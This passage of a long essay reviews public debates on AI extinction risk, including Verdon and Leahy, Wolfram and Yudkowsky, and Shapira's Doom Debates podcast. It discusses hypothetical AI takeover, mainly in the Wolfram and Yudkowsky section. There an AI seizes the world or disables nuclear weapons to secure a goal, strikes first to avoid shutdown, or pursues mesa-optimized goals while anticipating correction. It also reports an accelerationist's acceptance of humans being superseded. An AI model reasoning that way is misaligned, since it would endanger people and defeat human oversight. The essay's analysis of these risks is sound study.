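Waiting is reasonable if the danger gives enough warning. An accelerationist could say what would count as a warning, but Verdon didn't. Leahy, however, mostly assumed that AI was one of the fatal dangers, and a viewer who placed himself between the two camps complained that this was the claim Leahy needed to defend. MLST lists only five minutes under "AI discussion".

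The dice example also shows a weakness in the founders' case for variety. Markets benefit from failed experiments because other companies survive and learn from them, and Fisher's theorem likewise depends on survivors. Hsu suggested that doomers would accept as much variety as possible if they could cut the risk of a disaster for humanity. Verdon replied that they couldn't have both, because breakthroughs come from the rare extreme events they would be removing. He has a point, since nobody can always tell in advance which experiment will be a breakthrough, but an experiment that kills everyone also ends all the others.

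### Who would do the controlling?

Verdon's strongest questions were about Leahy's alternative. MLST's longest chapter, at 36 minutes, is on institutions and regulation. Here the founders' point about hierarchies raises the hard question of who could stop a regulator with the power to stop anyone from building powerful AI.

Verdon went further with Hsu, arguing that a ban would have to cover every computer in the world and every person experimenting in a basement, because any country left out would win. He expected the power to enforce such a ban to attract the people who should not have it, and to let one of them take over everything at once. He said someone worse could push aside even a well-meaning founder of an AI company. He considered a large gap in AI capabilities between companies or countries the greatest danger, and wanted open source to close it.

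These questions are especially awkward for Leahy because he doesn't trust existing institutions either. He told Verdon that civilisation could not yet handle very powerful technology, though it might build systems that could. So he was asking institutions he distrusts to hold AI back while somebody improves them. He has since taken up that work himself, and the introduction on Beasley's podcast describes him as US director of ControlAI, working on proposals and legislation.

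As in the debate with Hotz, the amount of surveillance a ban would need depends on whether dangerous AI requires thousands of specialised chips. As the hardware gets cheaper, Verdon's objection and Leahy's reason for wanting limits both get stronger.

### The quarrel afterwards

Both men said the debate was good. The Society Library, which maps arguments, later charted it, according to the notes for the ML Street Talk video.

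Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares many of Leahy's fears about AI, took 80 notes on the debate and concluded that there was more than one version of Beff Jezos. One was reasonable, accepted trade-offs and asked excellent questions. Another made sweeping claims about growth, then retreated to the reasonable version's positions, often with a phrase like "all we are saying is". A third, which appeared only on Twitter, was abusive and mocking.

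The interview with Hsu supports the charge. In it, Verdon summed up his position as a plea to keep exploring and stay adaptable, which hardly anyone would oppose. He also said that people who reject acceleration are removing themselves from the gene pool. The two views are compatible, but agreeing with the first is no reason to accept the second.

Verdon accused Leahy of grandstanding. Mowshowitz thought the questions had a clear purpose, though he granted that some seemed meant to catch Verdon out. The debate was lopsided, with MLST's chapter on what Leahy himself would do starting after an hour and 43 minutes and lasting seven minutes. Leahy's habit of pushing a goal to its extreme would also embarrass almost anyone. A person who wants to stop AI, for example, could be asked whether human extinction would achieve that. Leahy's defenders answered that stopping AI is a means to an end, whereas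 Verdon presents growth as the measure of good. They are right about the founders' texts, but Leahy's questioning left Verdon defending a slogan for much of the time he could have spent on AI.

Leahy and Verdon also argued about violence. Leahy had said that every society limits competition and enforces those limits with state power, and he illustrated this with a thought experiment about a shot to the head. Verdon told him at the time that the example was a mistake, but did not seem alarmed. Later, on Twitter, he accused Leahy of calling for violence. Mowshowitz replied that Leahy had described the ordinary social contract, in which people give up private violence and leave force to the state, though he agreed that the example was a blunder. A viewer who sided with Leahy on nearly everything else found the example rude. In context, Leahy was neither making a threat nor encouraging one. But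 he had reminded listeners that a ban on AI would also ultimately depend on force, which is a large part of what Verdon objects to.

### Would it be good if AI replaced people?

Critics often accuse e/acc of welcoming human extinction, which a commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called a smear. The commenter said Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and differs from his critics mainly in trusting markets to keep AI aligned. Verdon told Hsu that markets turn self-interest into a kind of altruism. But they do this for people who have something to sell, and people may have little to offer machines that do everything better.

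Verdon hopes for a partnership between humans and AI. He told Hsu that some people would stay biological, perhaps with genes improved by AI, others would merge with machines, and some machines would be fully independent. He thinks today's AIs have little interest in their own survival and that threats to bomb data centres could give later ones a reason to fight. This fits poorly with his theory that what lasts will be whatever is best at capturing energy and preserving itself, which is much the same reason Yudkowsky and other doom proponents fear AI.

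An accelerationist who writes as Lumpenspace went further in a 2026 conversation with Shapira, *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. He saw about a 30 percent chance that no biological humans will exist, probably within two generations. He called this being "superseded" and was fine with it, because he values very little of what humans share with monkeys. He put the chance of a universe with nothing of value at close to zero.

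Lumpenspace compared people today to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans. A modern city would have terrified *Australopithecus*. He was glad that it never got the chance to align us with its goals. He expected superintelligence to create valuable things that people cannot understand, even if they look horrible to us.

Shapira was open to digital successors in principle. He objected that people who take this view end up endorsing whatever wins, even if it spreads like a cancer. The comparison with *Australopithecus* doesn't resolve this objection. Humans are pleased with how evolution turned out because they judge it by human standards, and a civilisation of paperclip makers would be just as pleased with its own history.

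Lumpenspace therefore needs a reason to expect successors worth having. He agreed that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless but said no superintelligence would make one, because doing so would be boring. He argued that smarter animals have more varied goals and can revise them, and said he could not imagine John von Neumann devoting his life to sudoku. He didn't claim that intelligence would make an AI moral by human standards. Shapira asked where the boredom would come from if nobody had programmed it in. Lumpenspace first said that no such agent would exist, but later said that it could exist and would lose to agents that wanted intelligence for its own sake.

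That second claim is easier to test, and Shapira answered it well. He said that an AI that wants only copies of itself can still make itself smarter until it has won, and then fill the universe with copies. Lumpenspace replied that self-improvement would change what the AI wanted, and pointed out that intelligent humans use condoms instead of reproducing as much as they can. Yudkowsky had used the same example on Bankless to argue for doom. The example shows that goals can drift as minds develop, but not that they drift towards anything people would recognise as valuable.

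Lumpenspace told Shapira that he didn't care much about thermodynamics and started from intelligence and evolution instead. This lets him directly dismiss an empire of paperclip factories around a million stars as worthless. The same empire would score very well on Verdon's scale, so Verdon has to bring in consciousness to explain what is wrong with it. But when asked when humans would be superseded, Lumpenspace said he hoped it would be "not too late", whereas Verdon hopes to keep them around.

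## Can a machine want things, and can anyone predict it? Stephen Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hotz and Verdon both expected powerful AIs to pursue goals of some kind. Stephen Wolfram asked Yudkowsky why anyone should describe a machine in terms of goals at all, in a conversation of more than four hours that MLST released in November 2024. He also questioned whether any mind, however intelligent, can predict what complicated programs will do, and why human extinction would be worse than some other computation replacing people.

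Yudkowsky considers the outcome close to certain. His institute, MIRI (2025), wrote in its notice of the conversation that he objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would say "asteroid risk" about an asteroid heading straight for Earth. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead from its position and speed. Wolfram doubts that anyone can do the same for an AI.

### A one-line program that is hard to predict

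Wolfram calls the difficulty computational irreducibility. It came up within seven minutes, and he kept returning to it. His best-known example is Rule 30, a program that colours rows of cells black or white. The starting row is white except for one black cell. Every later cell depends on three cells in the row above, the one directly overhead and its two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

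Write 1 for black and 0 for white. OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. These are the first four rows:

```
Start           1
Step 1        1 1 1
Step 2      1 1 0 0 1
Step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

For example, the middle cell at step 2 has three 1s above it, so the OR gives 1, and 1 XOR 1 makes the cell 0.

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and shows no obvious pattern. Someone following the rule has to fill in about half a million cells to find the middle cell after 1,000 steps, even after leaving out those too far away to matter. Wolfram conjectures that there is no real shortcut.

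Rule 90, a close relative, is much easier to predict. Each new cell is the XOR of its left and right neighbours, which makes the pattern symmetrical. The middle cell's two neighbours therefore always match, and the XOR of two equal cells is 0, or white. So we can tell that the middle cell will be white after a billion steps without running them.

Some facts about Rule 30 have proofs. For example, two neighbouring columns can't both end up repeating themselves:

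1. The rule also works backwards, since left = new cell XOR (centre OR right). Anyone who knows the history of two neighbouring columns can work out the column to their left.
2. Suppose that from some step onwards both columns repeat every 50 steps. Then the column to their left does too, and so does every column further left.
3. Far enough to the left, a column is still white 50 steps after the repetition starts, because the pattern hasn't reached it. If it repeats every 50 steps, it has to stay white forever.
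4. But the left edge of the pattern is always black, so the column turns black when the pattern arrives. This is a contradiction.

The same argument works for any other number of steps. It doesn't rule out the middle column repeating on its own. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about that column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n units of work. Even if the answer to the last question is yes, a large shortcut could still exist, because following the rule takes about n²/2 units.

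Mathematicians know more about Rule 110, which has the same form as Rule 30. Matthew Cook proved that it can run any computer program if someone chooses the right starting row. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so no method can answer every question about the distant future of Rule 110.

Wolfram goes well beyond these proofs. In his principle of computational equivalence, he proposes that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated computations, whether they happen in a brain, a computer or a storm. This is a hypothesis about nature, and it doesn't identify which questions about a particular system are hard.

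Some questions about an irreducible system are easy to answer. Wolfram told Walker, in *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, that there are infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", where somebody finds a way to jump ahead. He thinks scientific laws and inventions come from these pockets. The left edge of Rule 30's pattern is one, because it is black after any number of steps. What irreducibility means for AI depends on which of an AI's future actions are predictable, like that edge, and which are irreducible, like the middle of the pattern.

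### Does irreducibility hold back the AI or its makers?

If Wolfram is right that no intelligence can find a shortcut through everything, a superintelligence has limits too, which is reassuring. But his idea also means nobody can guarantee what an AI will do.

Weather forecasting suggests how limited a superintelligence's foresight could be. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a billion times more precise would extend it by 30 days. If wars and markets behave the same way, even an extremely clever planner can't predict them far ahead. That would count against scenarios in which an AI plans a long takeover in advance and every step succeeds the first time.

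An AI could often manage without such forecasts, though. A sailor doesn't need to predict every wave, because she can watch what the boat does and correct its course. A planner can also avoid what it can't predict. Nobody knows which weeds will come up in a field next spring, but a builder who paves the field can predict that few weeds, if any, will grow there. People also face the same limits as an AI. Yudkowsky's example on Bankless was Stockfish, which can't calculate every possible game of chess any more than people can, but still beats every human.

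Wolfram seems less troubled by being outmatched. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blogger's write-up, reports him saying that he has long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too. That experience is reassuring only if future AIs are like his computers, which did what he told them, or like the weather, which isn't trying to get anything from him.

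In a question session the following year, Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he also said that language models, like humans, can't run code in their heads and have to call on outside tools. He would like to think that his own company's technology is by far the best such tool, and he has an obvious interest in saying so. The limit applies only to a model on its own, because a model with access to a computer can run the code there, just as a person can.

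The argument about guarantees is sound at its core when applied to the makers of AI. Nobody can build a checker that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, does harm if the checker labels it safe, and otherwise does nothing. The checker would be wrong about that program either way.

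But developers only need to build one powerful AI that they can check, not a checker that works on every program. For example, a program can be written so that it is easy to prove it will only ever print "yes" or "no". Engineers certify aircraft wings without predicting every eddy in the airflow. AI is harder to check because developers train huge networks without first choosing a structure they know how to analyse, and because nobody can define "does no harm" precisely enough to prove it. Those problems could have solutions even if Wolfram is right about irreducibility.

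If an AI did want something that people didn't, irreducibility would probably favour the AI. It could choose the plan whose results were easiest to predict, while its makers would need safeguards that worked in every situation it might create. But the makers go first and can decide what to build, which gives them an advantage.

A commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a post by a listener who thinks AI will kill everyone, suspected that Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on irreducibility. That is mostly right, because the argument requires an AI to be better than people at getting what it wants, not to foresee everything. Irreducibility matters more for what people can do about the danger, since it rules out a single test that would work on every possible AI.

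### Why would extinction be worse than other computation?

About 20 minutes in, Wolfram and Yudkowsky moved on to whether another kind of mind might succeed humans. MLST lists a chapter at 33:24 on whether human consciousness has a moral value that other computation lacks. Wolfram asked why human extinction would be bad if other computation continued. The question comes naturally from his principle, because if a brain and a storm are equally sophisticated, a universe without people is no less sophisticated than this one.

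Yudkowsky wanted to judge the matter from a human point of view. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account, describes him as seeming frustrated that he couldn't get Wolfram to agree that everyone dying is bad and that people should find out whether it will happen. When Yudkowsky talked about an AI doing bad things, Wolfram tended to ask what "bad" means. The listener thought Yudkowsky was entitled to set that question aside, because people don't want to die, whatever the correct theory of ethics is.

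Yudkowsky had given a fuller answer in his 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*. He imagined a mind with nearly every human value except boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He argued that a good future depends on many values at once, and that losing even one could ruin it. He is therefore not committed to keeping the universe for biological humans, but he expects an AI with badly chosen goals to leave behind no successor that anyone would be glad to have.

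Wolfram is right that physics doesn't rank one computation above another, but that doesn't mean all computations matter equally. If a computation's sophistication determined how much it mattered, the swirling air in a hospital's ventilation ducts would matter as much as the patients. Verdon's energy scale has the same flaw.

The question is more useful when people disagree about what would count as extinction. MLST's chapters on digital immortality (39:58) and brain emulation (43:30) concern minds that run on computers. If everyone had moved into a computer by 2070, there might be no biological humans left, even though nobody had died against their will. One of the post's commenters, who was otherwise impatient with Wolfram, accepted that we need to define what "human" will mean in 2070. This doesn't make it harder to recognise the case Yudkowsky fears, in which an AI kills people who want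 to live.

Wolfram took a similar approach to physics. He had told Walker that people perceive the world as a series of moments because light from 100 metres away arrives long before they notice what they are seeing. The light takes about a third of a microsecond to arrive, and a person needs roughly a tenth of a second to notice it. A mind that thought a million times faster would need only a tenth of a microsecond, which is less than the light's travel time, so it could not treat everything within 100 metres as happening now.

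Wolfram told Yudkowsky that an AI might therefore have a physics that is alien to us but also valid, though to us the AI would still appear to obey our physics. Yudkowsky agreed with both points and concluded, as Wolfram had not, that people can use their own description of the world to work out whether the AI will kill them. A factory built on farmland would be just as much of a problem for the people who needed the food if the AI had a different concept of space.

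### What "wanting" adds to a description of a machine

At 1:34:59 they began discussing whether talking about what an AI wants wrongly attributes human traits to it. A 21-minute chapter on two kinds of explanation followed at 1:48:10.

A mechanistic explanation describes causes. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. A goal-based, or teleological, explanation describes the result a system tends to bring about. In these terms, the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. Both explanations are true. Wolfram asked why anyone should use a goal-based explanation of a machine when the mechanism already accounts for everything it does. Yudkowsky answered that a chess program steers towards winning regardless of how people describe it.

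In 1890 the psychologist William James described a good test for this, which is to see how something responds to an obstacle. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if someone puts a card in the way, they press against it and stay there. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it or looks for a way round. Saying that Romeo wants to reach Juliet therefore lets us predict how he will respond to obstacles nobody has tried yet, whereas saying that the filings want to reach the magnet leads to a wrong prediction as soon as the card goes in.

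By this test, a strong chess program is like Romeo. If an opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. Someone with a complete account of its mechanism could predict its exact moves, but only by repeating its calculations, which might cover a hundred million positions before each move. Someone who knows only its goal can still predict that it will beat a beginner, as Yudkowsky had told the Bankless hosts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used chess computers to make this argument in 1971, and held that treating a system as having beliefs and desires is justified when it yields good predictions. In Wolfram's vocabulary, a goal can be a pocket of reducibility, because it lets an observer predict the result of a game without computing the moves that lead to it.

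Goal-based explanations fail when a system is weak or broken. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating will stay off and the room will get cold. Anyone who knows about the metal strip can predict this, but someone reasoning only from the thermostat's goal would still expect a room at 20 degrees. Safety researchers likewise need to understand an AI's mechanisms to know where it will behave in ways that its apparent goal wouldn't suggest.

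An observer also has to know what the goal is, which is easy with Stockfish but not with a large language model. A model that helps people in every test might be trying to help, trying to earn approval, or not steering towards anything very consistently. Yudkowsky is right that the danger is the same whether we call this "wanting" or "steering", but Wolfram's doubt is reasonable if he means that each AI needs testing to find out how strongly it steers and towards what.

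Another possible solution is to build an AI that only makes predictions and leaves people to act on them. MLST lists a chapter on prediction and agency at 1:38:09. The listener remembered the AI researcher Richard Ngo seeming to defend such a system in an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, and objected that it makes little difference if people then do whatever the AI tells them. If an engineer asks which reactor design will work, the AI has to search for a plan, and the engineer carries it out. The separation does remove one danger, because an AI without access to machines or money can't act the moment it finds a plan. Beyond that, it helps only if the engineer understands the plan well enough to spot a dangerous step.

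According to the same listener, Wolfram eventually became comfortable talking about systems that steer towards goals, without settling what it means to want something. He and Yudkowsky could then discuss which goals would be dangerous.

### Quirks of training that turn into goals

*Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* says that the two men "find one another by the 4th hour", in the chapters on goals that begin at 2:50:30. The listener noticed Wolfram's questions improving earlier, somewhere in the second hour. Both found the later discussion more relevant than the earlier one.

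Wolfram approached the problem in his own way, suggesting that a quirk nobody noticed during training might lead to unwanted behaviour later. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time so that it makes fewer errors. Many different settings can do equally well on the training examples, and chance helps determine which one training produces. He then suggested more generally that an AI will probably end up with at least one subgoal that no one intended. The listener, who had been frustrated for the first hour, called this an actual issue and enjoyed hearing the two work on it.

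Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated a small version in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI often ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour either goal. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the AI much better at going for it. Accidental goals do occur, then, and varied training can remove some of them if developers think of the right variation.

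At 3:19:44 the conversation turned to mesa-optimization. Training is a search for a network that scores well. If the network it finds also searches for ways to reach a goal, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one its developers rewarded. Yudkowsky's comparison of training with evolution rests on this possibility. A wrong goal does no harm when it only makes an AI run to the wrong end of a game, but an AI that plans well could pursue a wrong goal as skilfully as the right one and anticipate people's attempts to correct it.

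Wolfram accepted that unintended goals were likely but doubted that they would usually be lethal. As the listener understood it, he compared goals to mollusc shells. Molluscs grow in so many ways that they produce almost every shape a simple growth process allows, and each kind of shell has a place in the environment. A world containing AIs with every sort of goal might be just as varied.

The snail-shell comparison leaves out how much a system can change its surroundings. A snail with an odd shell can't remake the beach, but a superintelligence with an odd goal might have both a reason to remake its surroundings and the means to do it. The number of systems people build also matters, so asking whether goals are lethal "on average" can miss most of the danger. If only 1 in 100 accidental goals were lethal, and companies built 100 powerful AIs with unrelated accidental goals, there would be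 about a 63 percent chance that at least one had a lethal goal.

That calculation assumes the goals are unrelated, but 100 AIs trained in similar ways might share the same quirks, whether harmless or lethal. Other AIs might also stop the dangerous one, as Hotz hoped. Wolfram and Yudkowsky ended up disagreeing about how far training narrows the range of goals, much as Pope and Yudkowsky had in 2023.

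The listener didn't fully understand Yudkowsky's pessimism either, expecting AI to kill people mainly because programmers make mistakes. Even if they made none, the listener couldn't see why most ways of copying a strawberry, Yudkowsky's old test case, would destroy the planet. A commenter offered an explanation: copying a strawberry cell by cell might take decades of progress in nanotechnology, and a nuclear war in the meantime could ruin the project, so an AI that wanted to be nearly certain of success might decide to take over the world.

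The listener replied that disabling the nuclear weapons would take fewer resources. The commenter thought that wouldn't last, because governments could repair the firing mechanisms, or build new bombs from stockpiled uranium within a few months, and could mine and enrich more within a few years. To prevent this reliably, the AI would have to guard every stockpile with something like an army of drones, or persuade every nuclear power to disarm for good. Anyone who could do either could probably take over the world.

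This example shows how a harmless goal can lead to a dangerous plan, but it depends on how much certainty the AI wants. An AI that accepted a 90 percent chance of success could start work on the strawberry and leave the world's governments alone. The listener identified the remaining gap by asking what principle makes anything useful "go that hard", and neither of them had one. The listener's best attempt was that people would want to shut down any AI willing to kill them, which would give such an AI a reason to act first. That argument doesn't depend on a programming mistake, but it assumes an AI that is able to kill everyone and determined enough to prefer that to a compromise.

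Near the end, Wolfram told Yudkowsky that they had no shared intuition about the danger and that Yudkowsky should make his rough calculations more rigorous. The listener found this exasperating, because Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to build that intuition. But Wolfram's request was fair, because he had accepted that AIs will probably have unintended goals but still needed a reason to think that such goals usually end in extinction, and a shared intuition would not have told him how likely that was.

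### Was Wolfram right to question every word?

Many of the people who discussed the conversation on LessWrong already worried about AI, and they disagreed sharply about Wolfram. One commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* called him deliberately obtuse, compared him to a smart teenager, and recalled Yudkowsky complaining, roughly, that he was reporting a forest fire while Wolfram wanted to define fire first. Another thought Wolfram hadn't done the reading and gave Yudkowsky no real opposition. A third blamed Wolfram most but also faulted Yudkowsky for lingering on contrived examples and failing to persuade people new to his ideas.

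Wolfram's defenders thought he was doing what a scientist should. They believed he was often inclined to agree with Yudkowsky but felt obliged to examine each claim closely before accepting it. Critics answered that a scientist should also look up the main arguments before discussing them in public for four hours. The defenders replied that viewers could learn from watching a clever person encounter the arguments for the first time.

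Some of Wolfram's questions were more useful than others. Asking what "wanting" means led him and Yudkowsky to describe AI without relying on human feelings, and then to discuss accidental goals. But asking whether quarks have the same mass at every energy, an example the listener gave of his detours, could not have changed anyone's estimate of whether AI will kill people. The forest fire comparison is also a little unfair to Wolfram. People can see a fire without defining it, but Yudkowsky was making a prediction, and people have to agree on what a prediction means before they can check it.

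One commenter on the post predicted how the conversation would affect Wolfram. Wolfram had said near the end that he couldn't process much of it in real time, and the commenter expected him to think it over slowly, with his four children in mind. The commenter gave a 20 percent chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research, and a 6 percent chance that he would become more optimistic, but thought he would most likely stay silent or non-committal. In his question session almost a year later, Wolfram described language models as good at tasks that people can do immediately, such as telling a cat from a dog, and as potential users of his software.

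## How does the Doom Debates podcast work, and does it change minds?

In most of these debates, nobody recorded whether a speaker had changed their mind. On Doom Debates, Liron Shapira asks guests for their P(doom) near the start, which makes any change during the episode easier to see. Shapira, whose own P(doom) is about 50 percent, both hosts the show and debates the guests.

### Who makes the show, and who pays for it

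Shapira used to "hate-listen" to other podcasts. In a February 2026 talk to content creators, he complained that people such as the investor Marc Andreessen could dismiss the danger as just maths while the host nodded along. He wants his show to make more people aware of the risk and to improve the debate about it. These aims can conflict, because the first assumes the danger is real, while a good debate might show that it is smaller than he thinks. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, a fundraising page from mid-2026, he says the show's mission is to lower P(doom). He hopes that once people see experts and leaders treating extinction as an urgent risk, everyone will feel obliged to have a considered opinion about it.

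Shapira had released 167 episodes by early June 2026. Besides debates, he records interviews, livestreams and reactions to what other people have said. He worked alone for the first year. Then a viewer donated one bitcoin, and he hired a full-time producer, Ori Nagel, and had a studio built. Production now costs about $150,000 a year, and Shapira takes no income from the show. Viewers had given just over $200,000 by mid-2026, including $150,000 from one person. Advertising brings in about $5,000 a year.

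The audience is small and has not grown as Shapira expected. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a 2025 conversation with the hosts of another podcast, he said people were watching 30,000 hours a month, a figure that was doubling about every three months. At that rate it would have reached 480,000 hours a year later. The mid-2026 page lists more than 20,000 hours a month on YouTube, plus more than 10,000 podcast downloads. Shapira estimates that the Dwarkesh Podcast's audience is about 25 times as large. He told the content creators that 96 percent of his viewers were men.

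### The Doom Train

Shapira, who almost called the show Doom Train, compares the argument for doom to a train journey. Each stop is a reason to expect humanity will be fine, and anyone who rejects every reason ends up with a high P(doom).

In the 2025 episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he took Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, through eleven stops. Robins gave the probability that the reason at each stop was correct. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, and superalignment means aligning a superintelligence.

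| Stop | Robins's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence makes a mind morally good | 30% |
| 5. AI development is safe enough | 20% |
| 6. AI will improve at a manageable pace | merged with stop 5 |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% |
| 8. People can solve superalignment | 20% |
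| 9. Solving it will bring peace | 80% |
| 10. An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% |
| 11. Predicting doom is bad reasoning | no separate figure |

The list helps the host and guest find a crux by showing where their numbers differ widely. Shapira and Robins agreed on stops 2 and 3 and passed them in under a minute. At stop 4, Shapira's figure was 2 percent, far below Robins's, so they stayed there for about ten minutes. Robins thought that if moral truths exist, a very intelligent mind might discover and act on them. Shapira asked how a moral truth could physically affect a brain or a computer. He argued that people evolved morality because they benefited from cooperating, and that some psychopaths are highly intelligent. Robins said he could come down to 15 or 20 percent, but first wanted to hear from someone who believed the opposite.

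The train is less useful for calculating P(doom). Multiplying the chances that Robins stays on at each stop gives about 5.5 percent, whereas Robins used a flowchart and got 38 percent. Stop 9, peace after superalignment, accounts for most of the difference. Such peace is possible only if people solve superalignment, but the multiplication also removes 80 percent of the futures in which they fail. Without stop 9, the result is about 28 percent, and the rest of Robins's figure presumably comes from futures in which people align AI and then use it against each other.

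Shapira knows the stops aren't independent and warned Robins about multiplying them. He calls them a latticework of arguments. Eneasz Brodski, one of the other podcast's hosts, told him covering the whole list in every episode caused "train fatigue" and suggested focusing on a guest's one or two biggest objections. Shapira thought this was a good point. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (2026), a live debate in which the audience voted on when to change challengers, he defended only three claims.

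### Robin Hanson and the warning in the job figures

Robin Hanson, the economist who had answered Yudkowsky on Bankless, rejected the argument for doom at its first step. In *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), a 129-minute debate that Shapira released on 8 July, Hanson put P(doom) below 1 percent and thought AGI might be a century away. Shapira later published extracts with his own commentary in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*.

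Hanson measures AI's progress by the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. He said he would start to worry if companies began automating work much faster and the revenue of automation suppliers rose with it. Shapira looks instead at how many kinds of task AI can do, and how well. Driverless cars had replaced few drivers, but he was impressed that they could navigate San Francisco.

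They disagreed about whether the job figures would give enough warning. Hanson argued that earlier accelerations in growth had built up gradually, so anyone measuring the right thing could have seen them coming. He expected the next one to take about five years. Shapira compared AI to early humans, who escaped the ecosystem in which other species had kept each other in check. Hanson replied that those species had no councils to watch for threats and coordinate a response. In his commentary, Shapira added that tigers had decades to respond to the Industrial Revolution but could adapt only by natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years.

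Hanson's point about councils weakens the tiger example too, because governments can pass laws much faster than tigers can evolve. But governments would have little time under Hanson's own forecast. According to Shapira, Hanson's main scenario is that the world economy's doubling time falls from 15 years to two months. At that rate, a government that took a year to act on the job figures would be regulating an economy 64 times the size of the one it had measured.

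Hanson also argued that doom requires too many things to go wrong together. An AI would have to improve enormously, in many fields, without anyone stopping it. It would need to have goals and act on them, escape its makers' control, and end up with different values from theirs. Other AIs would also have to fail to stop it. If these seven conditions are independent and each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 percent.

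Shapira objected that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, and that he could do the same to the prediction that humanity survives. He also thought the conditions were connected. For example, an AI that had improved enormously and had different values would be much harder to monitor. If the first condition has a 50 percent chance and each of the other six has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones are met, the chance of all seven is 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27 percent. Hanson asked what single event would make the conditions occur together, and Shapira answered that a mind far more intelligent than any human would.

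Hanson doubted that intelligence works like that. He thought humans overtook other animals mainly through culture, by copying and accumulating each other's innovations, so he expected future progress to be spread across the whole economy too. Shapira thought better brains came first, and that apes with better brains would soon have a better culture. He pointed to AlphaZero, which became extremely good at chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture, but it could play millions of games against itself and learn at once who had won. Someone developing a drug or running a company gets slower and more expensive feedback.

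Shapira identified two cruxes: whether a single mind can become vastly more capable than humanity, and whether economic data would reveal the danger in time. Neither man changed his position, but Shapira considered the debate a success. He wrote that he looks only for the belief that would change his guests' conclusion and doesn't try to win or to convince them, because that isn't realistic. By February 2026 he was describing his aim differently. He told the content creators that he asks guests why their P(doom) is below 50 percent and tries to change their minds.

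When a reader of the commentary asked Shapira what would change his own mind, he said his P(doom) would fall if human-level AI turned out to be 50 or more years away, if governments treated the danger as an emergency and coordinated a pause, or if alignment proved easier than it seemed. He thought the last was unlikely because he had heard only weak arguments for it.

### Mike Israetel and Richard Hanania

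Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist with a large YouTube following, first debated Shapira in 2025. Shapira told Robins that Israetel had argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its own survival would want to study people and would avoid disturbing a planet with eight billion of them. This argument is stop 10, and it depends on whether people would be worth more to such an AI than the land and energy they use.

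Curiosity alone gives the AI a reason to keep some people, but not to keep eight billion or leave them free. Biologists can learn a lot about wolves from a few packs. A better argument for Israetel's side is that extinction can't be undone, so an AI that isn't sure what it will want to know later has a reason to wait. How long it waits depends on how much it loses by leaving the Earth alone. Robins gave this stop 1 percent and called it "just cope". On 12 May 2026, Doom Debates released another debate between Israetel and Shapira, which ran just over two hours. The question in its title was still whether AI would kill everyone or make everything awesome.

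Richard Hanania, a political writer, disagrees with the case for AI doom at several points, which he explained in an essay before his debate with Shapira in June 2025. He found the arguments somewhat compelling but had always felt that they were wrong. He admitted that this could be motivated reasoning, because he didn't want to give up his other interests for a narrow technical problem.

The chapter list for *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira* includes seven of Hanania's objections. He thought that extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns, that alignment might be fairly easy, and that an AI might seek power only if someone programmed it to. He also thought that AIs might be benevolent, negotiate with people or keep each other in check, and that doomers might misunderstand what intelligence is.

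A skeptic can be unsure about every objection on a list like this and still expect humanity to survive. If each of the seven independently has a one-in-four chance of saving humanity, the chance that all of them fail is 0.75⁷, or about 13 percent. But several of Hanania's objections aren't independent, because they depend on how much power extra intelligence provides. The more it provides, the less a very clever AI has to negotiate and the less its rivals can restrain it, so those objections weaken together. That question was probably the main crux, and Hanania and Shapira spent almost 16 minutes on intelligence before they reached the list.

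Shapira introduced the episode as a chance to see whether either of them could change the other's P(doom). When he and Brodski discussed his past guests that summer, he could name only one, evidently Robins, whose P(doom) had changed, by five percentage points.

### The guest who moved

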